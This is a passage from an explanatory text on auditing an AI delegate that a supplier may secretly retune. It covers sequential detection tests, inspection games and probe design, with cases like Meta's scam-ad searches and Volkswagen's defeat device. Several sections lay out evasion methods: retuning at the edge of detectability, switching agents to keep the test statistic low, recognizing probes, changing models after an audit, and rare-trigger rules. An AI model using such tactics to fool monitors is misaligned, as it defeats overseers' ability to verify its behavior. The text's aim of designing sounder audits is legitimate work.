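A principal who knows the detection bound can choose a change with the bound in mind. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, model this as a game between an agent, which corresponds to the principal, and a monitor, which corresponds to the counterpart. The principal chooses a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. In each round:

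1. A prompt arrives at random from a fixed distribution, and the principal's policy responds to it.
2. The counterpart updates a sequential test, which may have at most probability α of ever raising an alarm if the principal uses the announced policy.
3. If the test raises an alarm, the game ends.

The principal's payoff is the sum of its rewards up to and including the round of the alarm. The counterpart's payoff is minus the number of rounds, so it wants to detect a change as soon as possible.

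Harris and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the announced policy earns the principal a negative average reward, while some other policy earns a positive one. Otherwise, the principal could collect rewards forever under the announced policy without cheating. If the announced policy does earn something, the principal can subtract that amount from the rewards, along with the minimum gain that would make a change worthwhile. The second assumption is that the counterpart can detect any altered policy in a finite time on average.

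The counterpart's best reply is an SPRT that compares the announced policy with the one the principal really uses. The principal's best reply takes a few more steps. Its total reward is, on average, the reward per round times the number of rounds before the alarm, and the number of rounds is about ln(1/α)/KL. The principal cannot influence α, so it maximizes

E[r] / KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward per round, π is its policy and π_ref is the announced one. Let β* be the highest value this ratio can reach. No policy can then make E[r] − β* · KL(π, π_ref) greater than zero, and a policy that achieves the best ratio makes it exactly zero. The principal can therefore find its best policy by maximizing reward minus a penalty of β* for each nat of divergence. The solution is

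π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β*) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The principal keeps the announced policy but makes each response more or less likely according to how much it earns. Developers already use this kind of penalty in ordinary fine-tuning to keep a model close to its original behavior, so a principal that wanted to cheat could use standard tools.

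The coefficient β* is the most reward the principal can gain per nat of evidence it reveals. The principal's expected total reward before detection is about β* · ln(1/α). In the delivery contract, suppose each unfair ruling earns the supplier one unit, and the scheme is worth running only if it gains more than 0.02 units per dispute over the announced agent. The best policy then has β* ≈ 1.466 and a fair-ruling rate of 90.6 percent, which nearly doubles the announced agent's odds of an unfair ruling.

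| Fair rulings after retuning | Divergence per dispute (nats) | Average time to detection | Extra units before costs | Extra units after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0010 | 232 weeks | 46 | −46 |
| 93% | 0.0038 | 61 weeks | 24 | 0 |
| 90.6% | 0.0166 | 14 weeks | 12 | 6.75 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 3.3 weeks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Without the cost of 0.02 per dispute, the supplier would always gain more in total from a smaller change, because detection time grows faster than the gain per dispute shrinks. Small, long-running changes are therefore most attractive when retuning costs almost nothing, as when the supplier only has to edit a system prompt.

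The formula multiplies the probability of every ruling with the same outcome by the same factor, so the unfair rulings are worded just as they would have been under the announced agent. If a supplier matched the formula exactly, the full text of the rulings would give the buyer no more evidence than the outcomes alone.

### How well the test worked on real models

Real fine-tuning is much less precise. To test their theory, Harris and colleagues imagined a company that hosts an open-weight model and charges by the token, which gives it a reason to make the model write more. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, to write longer stories in response to the prompt "Once upon a time". The monitor had the original model and knew the company's incentive but did not have the altered model, so it ran the same kind of fine-tuning independently and used the result as Q in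 its SPRT.

The researchers compared this with a test that used the company's actual altered model as Q, which no real auditor would have. They also tried a mixture test that averages the ratios for models fine-tuned with different penalties. The table gives the average number of stories before an alarm at α = 0.05, with the false alarm rate on the unaltered model in brackets. The margin plays the same role as the supplier's 0.02 per dispute.

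| Model and margin | Actual altered model | Monitor's own version | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00 (0%) | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49 (4%) | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89 (3%) | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75 (4%) | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) |

The monitor caught the altered model within seven stories on average, even though it had to guess what the company had done. On Llama, guessing made it two to three times slower than the test that had the actual model. Each result comes from 100 trials, so the 6 percent false alarm rate is consistent with the 5 percent limit, but the mixture test's 20 percent is not. In theory, averaging the ratios preserves this limit, so the probabilities the test calculated may not have matched how the stories were generated.

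Detection was this fast partly because a story can run to 2,048 tokens and fine-tuning had changed a lot of them. With the smallest margin on Llama, each story must have carried roughly 1.2 nats of evidence or more, about 17 times as much as a yes-or-no outcome in the delivery contract when fair rulings fall to 85 percent. The theory describes very small values of α and long detection times, so its prediction of the principal's best choice is only a rough guide when an alarm comes after one or two stories.

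### When the buyer knows less than the monitor

The monitor in the experiment could compute the probability of every story under the original model. Only an arbitrator who holds the supplier's weights and prompt could do the same for rulings. The arbitrator could also follow the monitor's approach by fine-tuning its own copy to overcharge buyers and using it as Q.

The buyer can estimate outcome probabilities from its stored sample, but 200 rulings give only a rough estimate. If ten of the 200 were unfair, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9 percent. If it had been 7 percent all along, the test described above would have up to an 11 percent chance of falsely flagging an honest supplier, instead of 1 percent. To reduce this risk, the buyer could treat any rate up to 9 percent as unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues show that the divergence in the bound is then the distance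 from Q to the nearest behavior that counts as unchanged. Detecting a rise to 15 percent would then take about 247 disputes, or 12 weeks, and a rise from 5 to 7 percent would no longer count as a change. A larger stored sample would narrow the range of rates the buyer has to treat as unchanged.

The buyer also has to guess Q. A test built for a rise to 15 percent unfair rulings gains evidence, on average, only if the real rate is above about 9 percent. If the supplier raises the rate only to 7 percent, the likelihood ratio tends to shrink, and the buyer has at most about an 11 percent chance of ever raising an alarm. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests averaging the likelihood ratios over a range of plausible changes. If the buyer gives equal weight to rates of 7, 10 and 15 percent, detecting any one of them takes at most about a quarter longer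 than with a test built for that rate alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that some extra delay is unavoidable when the possible changes can be arbitrarily close to the announced behavior.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for testers who cannot compute probabilities. It needs only a score between 0 and 1 for each reply, such as the buyer's share of the cost. A small neural network learns from earlier scores and bets on how the old and new models will differ in the next batch. The test raises an alarm when the winnings reach 1/α times the starting stake. The tester can also set a tolerance for small changes.

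Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and measured how toxic the replies became. With up to 2,000 samples, their test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 percent of the time at α = 0.05, and false alarms stayed below 5 percent. The buyer could not match this with its stored rulings. The test compares each new reply with one from the announced model, so the February sample would run out after 200 disputes.

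### Principals who don't fit the model

The principal in the game picks one policy and sticks to it, but a supplier that knows the buyer's test could switch between agents. It sees every ruling, so it can calculate the running ratio and return to the announced agent whenever the ratio gets close to 100. Against a test built for 15 percent unfair rulings, it could run the retuned agent about 40 percent of the time indefinitely. About 9 percent of its rulings would then be unfair in the long run, just below the rate at which the ratio tends to rise. A test that averages over several possible changes would detect this, because one of them would be close to 9 percent.

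An alarm in the game ends the relationship, and the principal loses only its future rewards. In a real contract, an alarm could also trigger a penalty. In the example with a cost of 0.02 per dispute, the best scheme earns the supplier 6.75 units before detection, so a penalty worth seven unfair rulings would make it unprofitable. But a buyer that has dropped its other suppliers may have to keep using the agent after an alarm. The supplier then keeps earning, so the time to detection does little to limit its gains.

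The model's calculation of total reward also depends on the principal caring about the sum of many similar rewards, so it fails when one decision carries most of the stakes. Suppose the contract produces one dispute over a lost shipment worth as much as 500 ordinary ones. The supplier can run the announced agent on every ordinary dispute and replace it only for this one, so the ordinary rulings give the buyer no evidence of the change. Even if the replacement is certain to rule against the buyer, its single ruling can multiply the ratio by at most 1/0.05, or 20, which can't trigger an alarm if the ratio has stayed near 1. The supplier gains 500 units, compared with 6.75 from the best steady scheme.

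Evidence of a change is stronger when the announcement rules something out completely. If the announced agent never charges a buyer more than half without citing a delivery record or photograph, P assigns zero probability to a ruling that does so, and one such ruling proves a breach. The proof comes after the decision, so it helps only if the buyer can get the ruling reversed.

A state that announces how an AI system will respond to a border incident may face only one such incident in ten years. Its rival has no routine decisions to observe and cannot undo the response afterward, so any evidence from the system's behavior has to come from earlier tests on similar cases.

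## How often to probe: inspection games

If a delegate's ordinary decisions don't reveal enough, the counterpart has to test the delegate on cases the counterpart chooses. Each round of tests, here called a probe, takes money and staff time, so the counterpart wants to probe rarely. A principal that knows this may retune its delegate, hoping that no probe comes. Game theorists model this conflict between an inspector and someone who has promised to follow a rule as an inspection game.

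Early work on inspection games concerned arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyzes an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector announce its plan in advance. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance, and treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing.

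### Why neither side can be predictable

The game divides the delivery contract into periods of five weeks, or 100 disputes. In each period, the supplier either keeps the announced agent or runs a retuned one that charges the buyer the whole cost in one out of ten disputes. The buyer either probes or doesn't, and each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Five numbers describe the stakes, and all except d are in units of the supplier's gain from one unfair ruling.

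- g = 10 is the supplier's gain from a change that the buyer does not notice.
- L = 25 is the buyer's loss from such a change. It exceeds g because the buyer has set its own prices on the assumption of even splits.
- c = 1 is the cost of a probe.
- d = 0.8 is the chance that a probe catches a change, which is lower for smaller changes.
- P = 40 is what the supplier loses if the buyer catches it.

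A probe might consist of 60 test disputes, with an alarm if seven or more rulings are unfair. If the announced agent rules unfairly 5 percent of the time and the retuned one 15 percent, this probe catches the change 82 percent of the time, rounded to 0.8 in the example. After catching a change, the buyer has the period's rulings corrected and loses only the cost of the probe. The game leaves out anything the buyer learns from real disputes, so it fits a state with few real decisions to observe even better than it fits the buyer.

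| | Supplier keeps the agent | Supplier retunes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer probes | Buyer −1, supplier 0 | Buyer −6, supplier −30 |
| Buyer doesn't probe | Buyer 0, supplier 0 | Buyer −25, supplier 10 |

The buyer's −6 is the cost of the probe plus a 20 percent chance of losing 25. The supplier's −30 combines an 80 percent chance of losing 40 with a 20 percent chance of gaining 10.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. No cell of this table meets that condition. If the buyer always probed, the supplier would keep the announced agent, and the buyer could then save money by not probing. If the buyer never probed, the supplier would retune, and the buyer would want to start probing. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that make the other's two options equally good.

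If the buyer probes with probability p, retuning earns the supplier an average of

g − p · d · (g + P)

because a probe that catches the change takes away the gain and adds the penalty. Setting this to zero gives

p = g / (d(g + P)) = 10 / (0.8 × 50) = 25 percent

If the supplier retunes with probability q, a probe saves the buyer q · d · L on average and costs c. The two are equal when

q = c / (dL) = 1 / (0.8 × 25) = 5 percent

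The buyer loses c/d per period on average, which is 1.25 here, and the supplier gains nothing. This loss is always at least as much as the buyer would spend by probing every period. The buyer can't avoid it by simply deciding to probe every period, because once the supplier responded by behaving honestly, the buyer would be tempted to stop.

These formulas require dL > c and d > g/(g + P), which is 0.2 here. If d were below 0.2, the supplier would profit from retuning even if the buyer probed in every period.

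### The penalty paradox

If the contract doubles the penalty to 80, the probing rate falls to 10/(0.8 × 90), or about 14 percent, but the supplier still retunes in 5 percent of periods because P does not appear in the formula for q. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not violations, a result known as the penalty paradox. The buyer spends 0.11 less per period on probes but catches fewer changes, so its average loss stays at 1.25.

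Similarly, a larger gain from cheating raises the probing rate but does not change the retuning rate. Cheaper or more sensitive probes do reduce retuning. Halving the cost of a probe halves the retuning rate to 2.5 percent.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the paradox prominent around 1990, when he argued that heavier penalties do not reduce crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the opposing view to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. A harsher punishment then deters more offenders if the probability of detection stays the same. In the inspection game, that probability falls because the inspector responds to the harsher punishment by inspecting less.

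The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly and how far inspectors reduce their inspections. If the buyer kept probing in 25 percent of periods after the penalty rose to 80, the supplier would lose an average of 8 per period by retuning, so it would stop retuning. The buyer might then find nothing for a year or two and probe less often, which would make retuning profitable again.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people do not adjust as fully as the theory predicts. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut found that higher penalties made inspectors check less, as the equilibrium predicts, but also made violations rarer, which it does not. A company that negotiates with the same customers for years may come closer to the equilibrium than experimental subjects, so a buyer cannot count on higher penalties to make violations rarer.

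Agarwal and colleagues find the paradox in a game between two AI models, in which one answers questions and the other decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for bad answers lowers the auditing rate and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. They also note that models in training adjust gradually and need not settle at the equilibrium, so they use a controller that keeps changing both models' rewards during training. With the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by as much as 52 percent relative to the best alternative they tried. The experiment supports adjusting incentives over time, but it did not isolate the effect of a heavier penalty.

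The paradox also depends on who receives the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If f is the fare, b the fine and e the cost of a check, then in equilibrium inspectors check a passenger with probability f/b, and the passenger travels without a ticket with probability e/b. A higher fine reduces both probabilities. Fare evasion falls because the transport authority keeps the fine and so has more reason to check.

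The delivery contract could likewise have the supplier pay the penalty to the buyer. The retuning rate would then be c/(d(L + P)), which is 1.9 percent with a penalty of 40 and 1.2 percent with a penalty of 80. But the buyer would profit from every alarm, so the contract should let an arbitrator decide whether an alarm is justified.

### Announcing the probing rate

The buyer can do much better by telling the supplier how often it will probe. Suppose it commits to probing in 26 percent of periods, chosen at random. The supplier would then lose an average of 0.4 per period by retuning, so it keeps the announced agent. The buyer loses only what it spends on probes, an average of 0.26 per period, compared with 1.25 in the unannounced game. A rate just above 25 percent brings that loss close to 0.25. The supplier is no worse off, because it earned nothing on average in the unannounced game.

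Maschler assumed that only the inspector could make such an announcement, because the other side has already given its word and can't openly threaten to break it. A supplier, for example, couldn't plausibly tell its customer that it planned to retune the agent in one period out of twenty. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the announcement works even at exactly 25 percent, where the supplier neither gains nor loses by retuning. If the supplier did retune at that probing rate, the buyer could stop it by raising the rate very slightly, so the only consistent outcome is for the supplier to stay honest.

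Announcing the rate also removes the penalty paradox. With a penalty of 80, the buyer need only announce a rate of about 14 percent. Its cost falls to about 0.14 per period, and the supplier still does not retune.

The danger is announcing too low a rate. At 24 percent, the supplier would gain 0.4 per period by retuning, so it would retune every time, and the buyer would lose about 20 per period. The buyer can't know the supplier's gain, g, exactly, so it should leave a margin. If g were 15 instead of 10, the threshold would be 34 percent. Announcing 50 percent would cost the buyer 0.50 per period and, if d stayed at 0.8, would deter any change worth up to about 26 units.

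A probing rate that deters a large change may not deter a small one. Suppose the supplier raises the share of unfair rulings from 5 to only 7 percent. It gains 2 units per period instead of 10, but the probe of 60 test disputes catches the change only about 12 percent of the time. Deterring this change takes a probing rate of about 38 percent, so the supplier could still profit from it when the buyer announces 26 percent. Announcing 40 percent would deter both changes.

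When one decision carries most of the stakes, a moderate probing rate works only with a very large penalty. At a rate of 25 percent and with d at 0.8, the penalty must be at least four times the gain. If a lost shipment is worth 500 ordinary unfair rulings, the penalty must be worth at least 2,000, which a contract with limits on liability would probably not allow.

### What makes the announcement credible

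After announcing a probing rate, the buyer has a reason not to follow it. If it believes the supplier is keeping the announced agent, each probe it skips saves it 1 unit. But a supplier that expects the buyer to skip probes will go back to retuning. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector randomize with a "roulette wheel" or another device whose odds the other side can verify.

The parties could build such a device from the hash commitments they used for the baseline:

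1. When the contract starts, the buyer generates a long random secret for each period and sends the supplier the hashes of these secrets.
2. At the start of each period, the buyer takes the latest numbers from a public lottery, joins them to that period's secret and hashes the result. It reads the hash as a number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below 0.26, the buyer probes at some point during the period.
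4. After the period, the buyer reveals the secret and, if it probed, identifies the test disputes. The supplier repeats the calculation.

The supplier can't predict a probe because it doesn't know the secret, and the buyer can't choose a convenient outcome because it fixed the secret before the lottery draw. The contract should also make the buyer pay more than 1 unit for each probe it skips. Alternatively, the buyer could pay an arbitrator in advance for all the contract's probes, so skipping one would save nothing. Identifying the test disputes has the drawback of showing the supplier what the buyer's tests look like.

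### A fixed number of probes

A budget or treaty may limit the number of probes over the life of an agreement, as in Dresher's problem. Suppose the supplier notices each probe after it ends, so it knows how many remain. It plans to retune the agent for at most one period. If no probes remain, it can retune safely and gain 10. If the buyer has enough probes for every remaining period, it probes in all of them and the supplier gains nothing.

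The other cases follow from these two. With two periods and one probe left, let p be the chance that the buyer probes now. If the supplier retunes now, it expects to gain 10 − 40p. If it waits, it gains 10 when the buyer uses the probe now and nothing otherwise, so it expects to gain 10p. The two expected gains are equal when p is 20 percent, and the supplier then expects to gain 2.

The same reasoning works for any numbers of periods and probes. Let w(n, m) be the supplier's expected gain with n periods and m probes left. Then

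p = (10 − w(n−1, m)) / (40 + w(n−1, m−1) − w(n−1, m))

w(n, m) = 10 − 40p

Each cell below gives the buyer's chance of probing in the current period, followed by the supplier's expected gain.

| Periods left | 1 probe left | 2 probes left | 3 probes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 |
| 2 | 20%, 2.0 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 |
| 3 | 16.7%, 3.3 | 23.8%, 0.48 | 100%, 0 |
| 4 | 14.3%, 4.3 | 22.2%, 1.1 | 24.7%, 0.12 |

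With four periods and one probe, the buyer uses the probe in each of the first three periods with probability 1/7 and saves it for the last with probability 4/7. If the buyer announces these odds, the supplier's best plan is to wait, because there is a 3/7 chance that the buyer uses its probe before the last period, and the supplier can then retune without risk. The supplier still expects to gain 4.3, even though the buyer probes at an average rate of 25 percent.

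Independent draws avoid this problem. If the buyer has a 26 percent chance of probing in each period, it also uses about one probe in four periods on average, but the supplier never knows that no more probes will come. The buyer's bill becomes unpredictable, though, with about a 6 percent chance of three or more probes in four periods. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device, instead of fixing the number of inspections.

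He also solved the game for an inspectee that may commit several violations. If an inspection always catches a violation in progress, and the ratio of penalty to gain is the same for every violation, the inspector's best probability of inspecting does not depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already gotten away with. This helps the buyer, which cannot know what the agent did in periods it did not probe.

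All of this assumes that the relationship ends when the buyer catches the supplier, but a buyer with no other suppliers may have to continue it. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a version in which the game continues, using the example of a company that may dump a truckload of toxic waste in a river each day instead of paying to dispose of it legally. If the company has enough waste to dump every day, the inspector inspects with the same probability each day until it has no inspections left or has enough to cover every remaining day. With the delivery contract's numbers, that probability is 25 percent. The buyer would often use up its probes early, which suggests that a buyer with no other suppliers should negotiate for more of them.

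### False alarms

In the example, a probe of an unchanged agent raises a false alarm about 3 percent of the time. Suppose each false alarm costs the buyer 5 units in staff time and delayed shipments. This adds to the cost of probing an honest supplier, so the equilibrium retuning rate in the unannounced game rises from 5 to about 5.7 percent. Even if probes were free, the buyer would still have an incentive to skip them, because each could raise a false alarm.

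False alarms also weaken the penalty. If the supplier pays 40 for every alarm, justified or not, honesty no longer protects it completely, and retuning costs it less by comparison. With a as the false alarm rate, the announced rate has to exceed

g / (d(g + P) − aP)

The buyer can make its test stricter or more lenient by changing how many unfair rulings out of 60 trigger an alarm. The last column of this table gives the buyer's average cost per period, including false alarms, at the lowest probing rate that deters the supplier.

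| Unfair rulings that trigger an alarm | False alarm rate | Chance of catching the change | Rate to announce | Buyer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 96% | 24.6% | 0.47 |
| 6 or more | 7.9% | 90% | 23.8% | 0.33 |
| 7 or more | 3.0% | 82% | 25.3% | 0.29 |
| 8 or more | 1.0% | 70% | 29.1% | 0.31 |

Seven is the best threshold here. A stricter test lets the buyer probe slightly less often but wastes more on false alarms, and a more lenient one requires more probes. False alarms matter more for the smaller change, from 5 to 7 percent unfair rulings. With an alarm at seven, the probing rate to announce rises from 38 to 49 percent, because a probe is only about four times as likely to flag the retuned agent as the honest one.

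In Avenhaus's model of arms control, the inspector always inspects, and it must credibly announce its false alarm rate, which sets the sensitivity of the test. A test that almost never raises an alarm invites violations. As the false alarm rate rises, it reaches a point where the inspected state gains nothing by cheating. The inspector does best by announcing exactly that rate, and the state then complies. For inspections that continue over many periods, *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) also assumes that the inspector tells the other side its procedure, and looks for simple criteria for choosing a good one. One possible criterion is the average time to an alarm, with and without a violation.

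At the seven-ruling threshold, these errors would also cost an honest supplier about 0.30 per period in undeserved penalties, roughly what the buyer spends. Before signing, the supplier would have good reason to ask for a way to contest an alarm.

### Auditing AI companies that must delete data

The nearest application to AI is *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which models a regulator that audits AI companies for compliance with requests to delete personal data. Deleting a record from storage does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Companies can reduce that influence with machine unlearning, which alters the trained model. More thorough unlearning tends to make the model perform worse, so companies have a reason to do less than the law requires.

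In the model, the company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. Each test gives only probabilistic evidence. If any test fails, the auditor declares a violation, fines the company and orders it to complete the unlearning. Lin and colleagues compare undisclosed audits, where both sides choose at the same time, with disclosed audits, where the auditor reveals the inspection intensity first. They prove that disclosure is more cost-effective, and in their experiments both the auditor and the company did better with it. This agrees with the result for announced probing rates, even though the company here can choose any degree of compliance, not just whether to obey or cheat.

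In their abstract, they report that disclosed auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 percent, but this is relative to an existing benchmark method, so it does not measure the benefit of disclosure alone. They also find that the auditor may need fewer tests when deletion requests increase, because the company responds by unlearning less thoroughly, which makes the violation easier to detect.

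The comparison with a delegate has limits. The company breaks its obligation by leaving too much of a model unchanged, whereas a principal breaks its promise by changing one. The buyer also lacks the auditor's legal powers to inspect and impose fines, and has only its contract and the agent's replies.

None of these inspection games directly models a retuned delegate. The sequential detection game of Harris and colleagues covers a principal that alters an announced policy, but its monitor tests every response at no cost, so the game doesn't address how often to probe. The rates for the delivery contract come from the general formulas with assumed costs, and they hold only if the supplier cannot tell a test dispute from a real one.

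## When the principal can recognize a probe

Every external test relies on the principal treating the tester's questions like anyone else's. A supplier that can tell a test dispute from a real one can have the announced agent rule on the tests and a retuned agent rule on everything else. The buyer's test rulings then all come from the announced agent, so no statistical analysis of them can reveal the change.

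A probe is much less likely to catch a change even if the supplier recognizes only some of the test disputes. The 60-dispute probe from the inspection game catches the retuned agent 82 percent of the time if the supplier recognizes none of them. If the supplier recognizes half and has the announced agent answer those, the rate falls to 39 percent. If it recognizes 70 percent, the rate falls to 20 percent, and the supplier then loses nothing by retuning even if the buyer probes in every period. If it recognizes all of them, the probe flags the agent only 3 percent of the time, which is its false alarm rate.

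### Predictable tests

A company that can predict what testers will look at doesn't need to spot individual probes. In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, described in Carrier Management (2025), Meta realized that the regulators were searching its public ad library as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they were finding none for days at a time. Japan did not impose the verification rule.

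Meta's spokesman said this was not misleading, since the company had also removed the ads from its platforms. The searches did accurately show the ads they returned, but they were no longer a good guide to the ads nobody was searching for, which were what the regulators wanted to know about. In the delivery contract, a buyer whose test disputes always concern frozen goods may get fair rulings on those and learn nothing about how disputes over other goods are decided.

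In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a platform that answers its users with one model and an auditor with another. The auditor can't see what the users get, so it compares the answers it receives with a reference, such as a labeled dataset, that it uses to judge which models are plausible. They prove that if the platform knows the reference, it can always find answers that satisfy the auditor's standard and also look honest, provided that some plausible model meets the standard. The auditor therefore has to keep its reference private.

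The 200 test disputes from February are therefore a poor choice for later probes, because the supplier's agent has already ruled on all of them. Rerunning them would expose a careless supplier but not one that had prepared. The buyer could instead write more than 200 disputes, pick 200 at random for the baseline and keep the rest secret. Because the choice was random, the announced agent should rule unfairly on the secret disputes at about the same rate as on the baseline disputes. Probing in 26 percent of periods over a two-year contract would use about 325 of the secret disputes.

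### Manipulation-proof auditing

A principal can also answer every test honestly and make its change afterward. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analyze this possibility as a game, building on earlier work by Yan and Zhang:

1. The platform declares what class of models it uses, such as decision trees.
2. The auditor puts a set of questions, S, to the platform's model and records the answers, which are genuine.
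3. The platform may then switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to every question in S.

The platform has to keep those answers the same because the auditor could repeat its questions. The auditor wants to measure a property of the model, μ. Godinot and colleagues use as μ the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions, such as a lender's approval rates for men and women. The audit is manipulation-proof if any two models that fit the recorded answers have values of μ within a small tolerance of each other. The largest possible difference in μ between two such models is called the diameter.

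Suppose the class is so flexible that it contains a model for every possible set of answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that the diameter is then

2 − (share of group 1 covered by S + share of group 2 covered by S)

If the auditor has checked a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women, the diameter is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Even if approval rates were equal among the people checked, the lender could switch to a model that favored either group by 90 percentage points and still repeat every recorded answer.

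The formula depends on how many members of each group the auditor asked about, but not on which ones. A model from such a class can answer each question independently, so one answer reveals nothing about the next. So no strategy for choosing questions can beat a random sample with the same number from each group, even one that adapts each question to previous answers. Godinot and colleagues extend this conclusion to models that can fit any audit set of up to a certain size while still predicting accurately elsewhere, as many large models can.

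The experiments covered four kinds of model and three datasets, on students' exam results, reoffending and income. The more easily a model could fit arbitrary answers, the more room the platform had to change it after the audit. In most cases, choosing the version that was hardest to audit lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent. The versions that predicted best were often fairly easy to audit, so an honest platform would tend to end up with one of those.

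These experiments used small models that give yes-or-no answers, and the theory concerns differences between groups. Applying the theory to a delegate that writes rulings is an extrapolation. But language models are far more flexible than decision trees, so a buyer should expect the unfavorable case.

Border inputs and evenly balanced disputes are good probes for catching a provider's routine update or a careless retuning. But if the principal knows the probes and makes sure the agent still answers them as before, they offer no more assurance about untested disputes than random probes would.

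Random sampling measures how a model behaves during the audit, but the guarantee fails because the switch happens after the audit ends. A buyer that keeps sending fresh, randomly chosen disputes could catch a later change, as long as the supplier doesn't recognize them as probes. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access. A counterpart might ask for hardware attestation, which can cover every ruling instead of a sample.

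### A rule for the largest dispute of the year

Random sampling misses some changes even when the supplier cannot recognize a probe. Suppose the supplier adds one sentence to its agent's instructions that makes the buyer pay the whole cost of any dispute over more than $200,000. Only the largest of about 1,040 disputes a year is that big. The agent handles the others as announced, so, like the lost shipment, they give the buyer no evidence of the change.

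A probe of 60 disputes resembling the buyer's usual business would have less than a 6 percent chance of including one above $200,000. Even if it did, one extra unfair ruling would probably not raise an alarm, since seven are needed. The buyer would need about 3,100 such disputes for a 95 percent chance of triggering the rule at least once.

If the buyer suspected a rule about large sums, it could detect the rule quickly. Unfair rulings on two large test disputes would multiply the likelihood ratio by up to 400, well past the threshold of 100. But the rule could depend on something other than the amount, and the buyer can't test every possibility. A large test dispute is also hard to pass off as genuine, because the supplier knows what it shipped. A probe looks less like ordinary business the more closely it targets a rare case.

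Limiting what the agent can decide may be cheaper. The contract could restrict it to disputes of up to $50,000 and send larger ones to a human arbitrator, which would cost little if only a few arise each year. A state that relies on a rival's announced response to border incidents can't exclude the rare cases this way, because they are the reason it wanted the announcement.

### The Volkswagen diesels

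Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working on a different question. In 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, so it looked for examples among European models sold in the United States. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the university's team received about $69,000 to test three cars.

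In the official test cycle at a California laboratory, two of the cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, half the legal limit or less. The team also fitted portable instruments to all three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and in the hills. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that the first car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 on these routes, and the second by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car mostly stayed within the limit. The team had checked all three for faults and found none.

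Repeating the laboratory test would only have made the cars look clean again. A badly chosen road test could have missed the problem too. The second car averaged six times the limit over a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady highway speed.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. Carder and colleagues later identified the two high emitters as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the study had raised questions about Volkswagen's emissions. In September 2015, almost 16 months after the team submitted its report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars contained a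 defeat device, which made the emissions controls work properly during tests but not in normal driving.

A gap between test and road results did not prove cheating by itself. ICCT has since pointed out that diesel vehicles generally emit more on the road than in certification tests, partly because of engine calibration, poor maintenance and badly designed test procedures. The engineers also had the cars and could drive them wherever they liked. The buyer lacks that advantage because its agent runs on the supplier's computers.

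### Defenses and their costs

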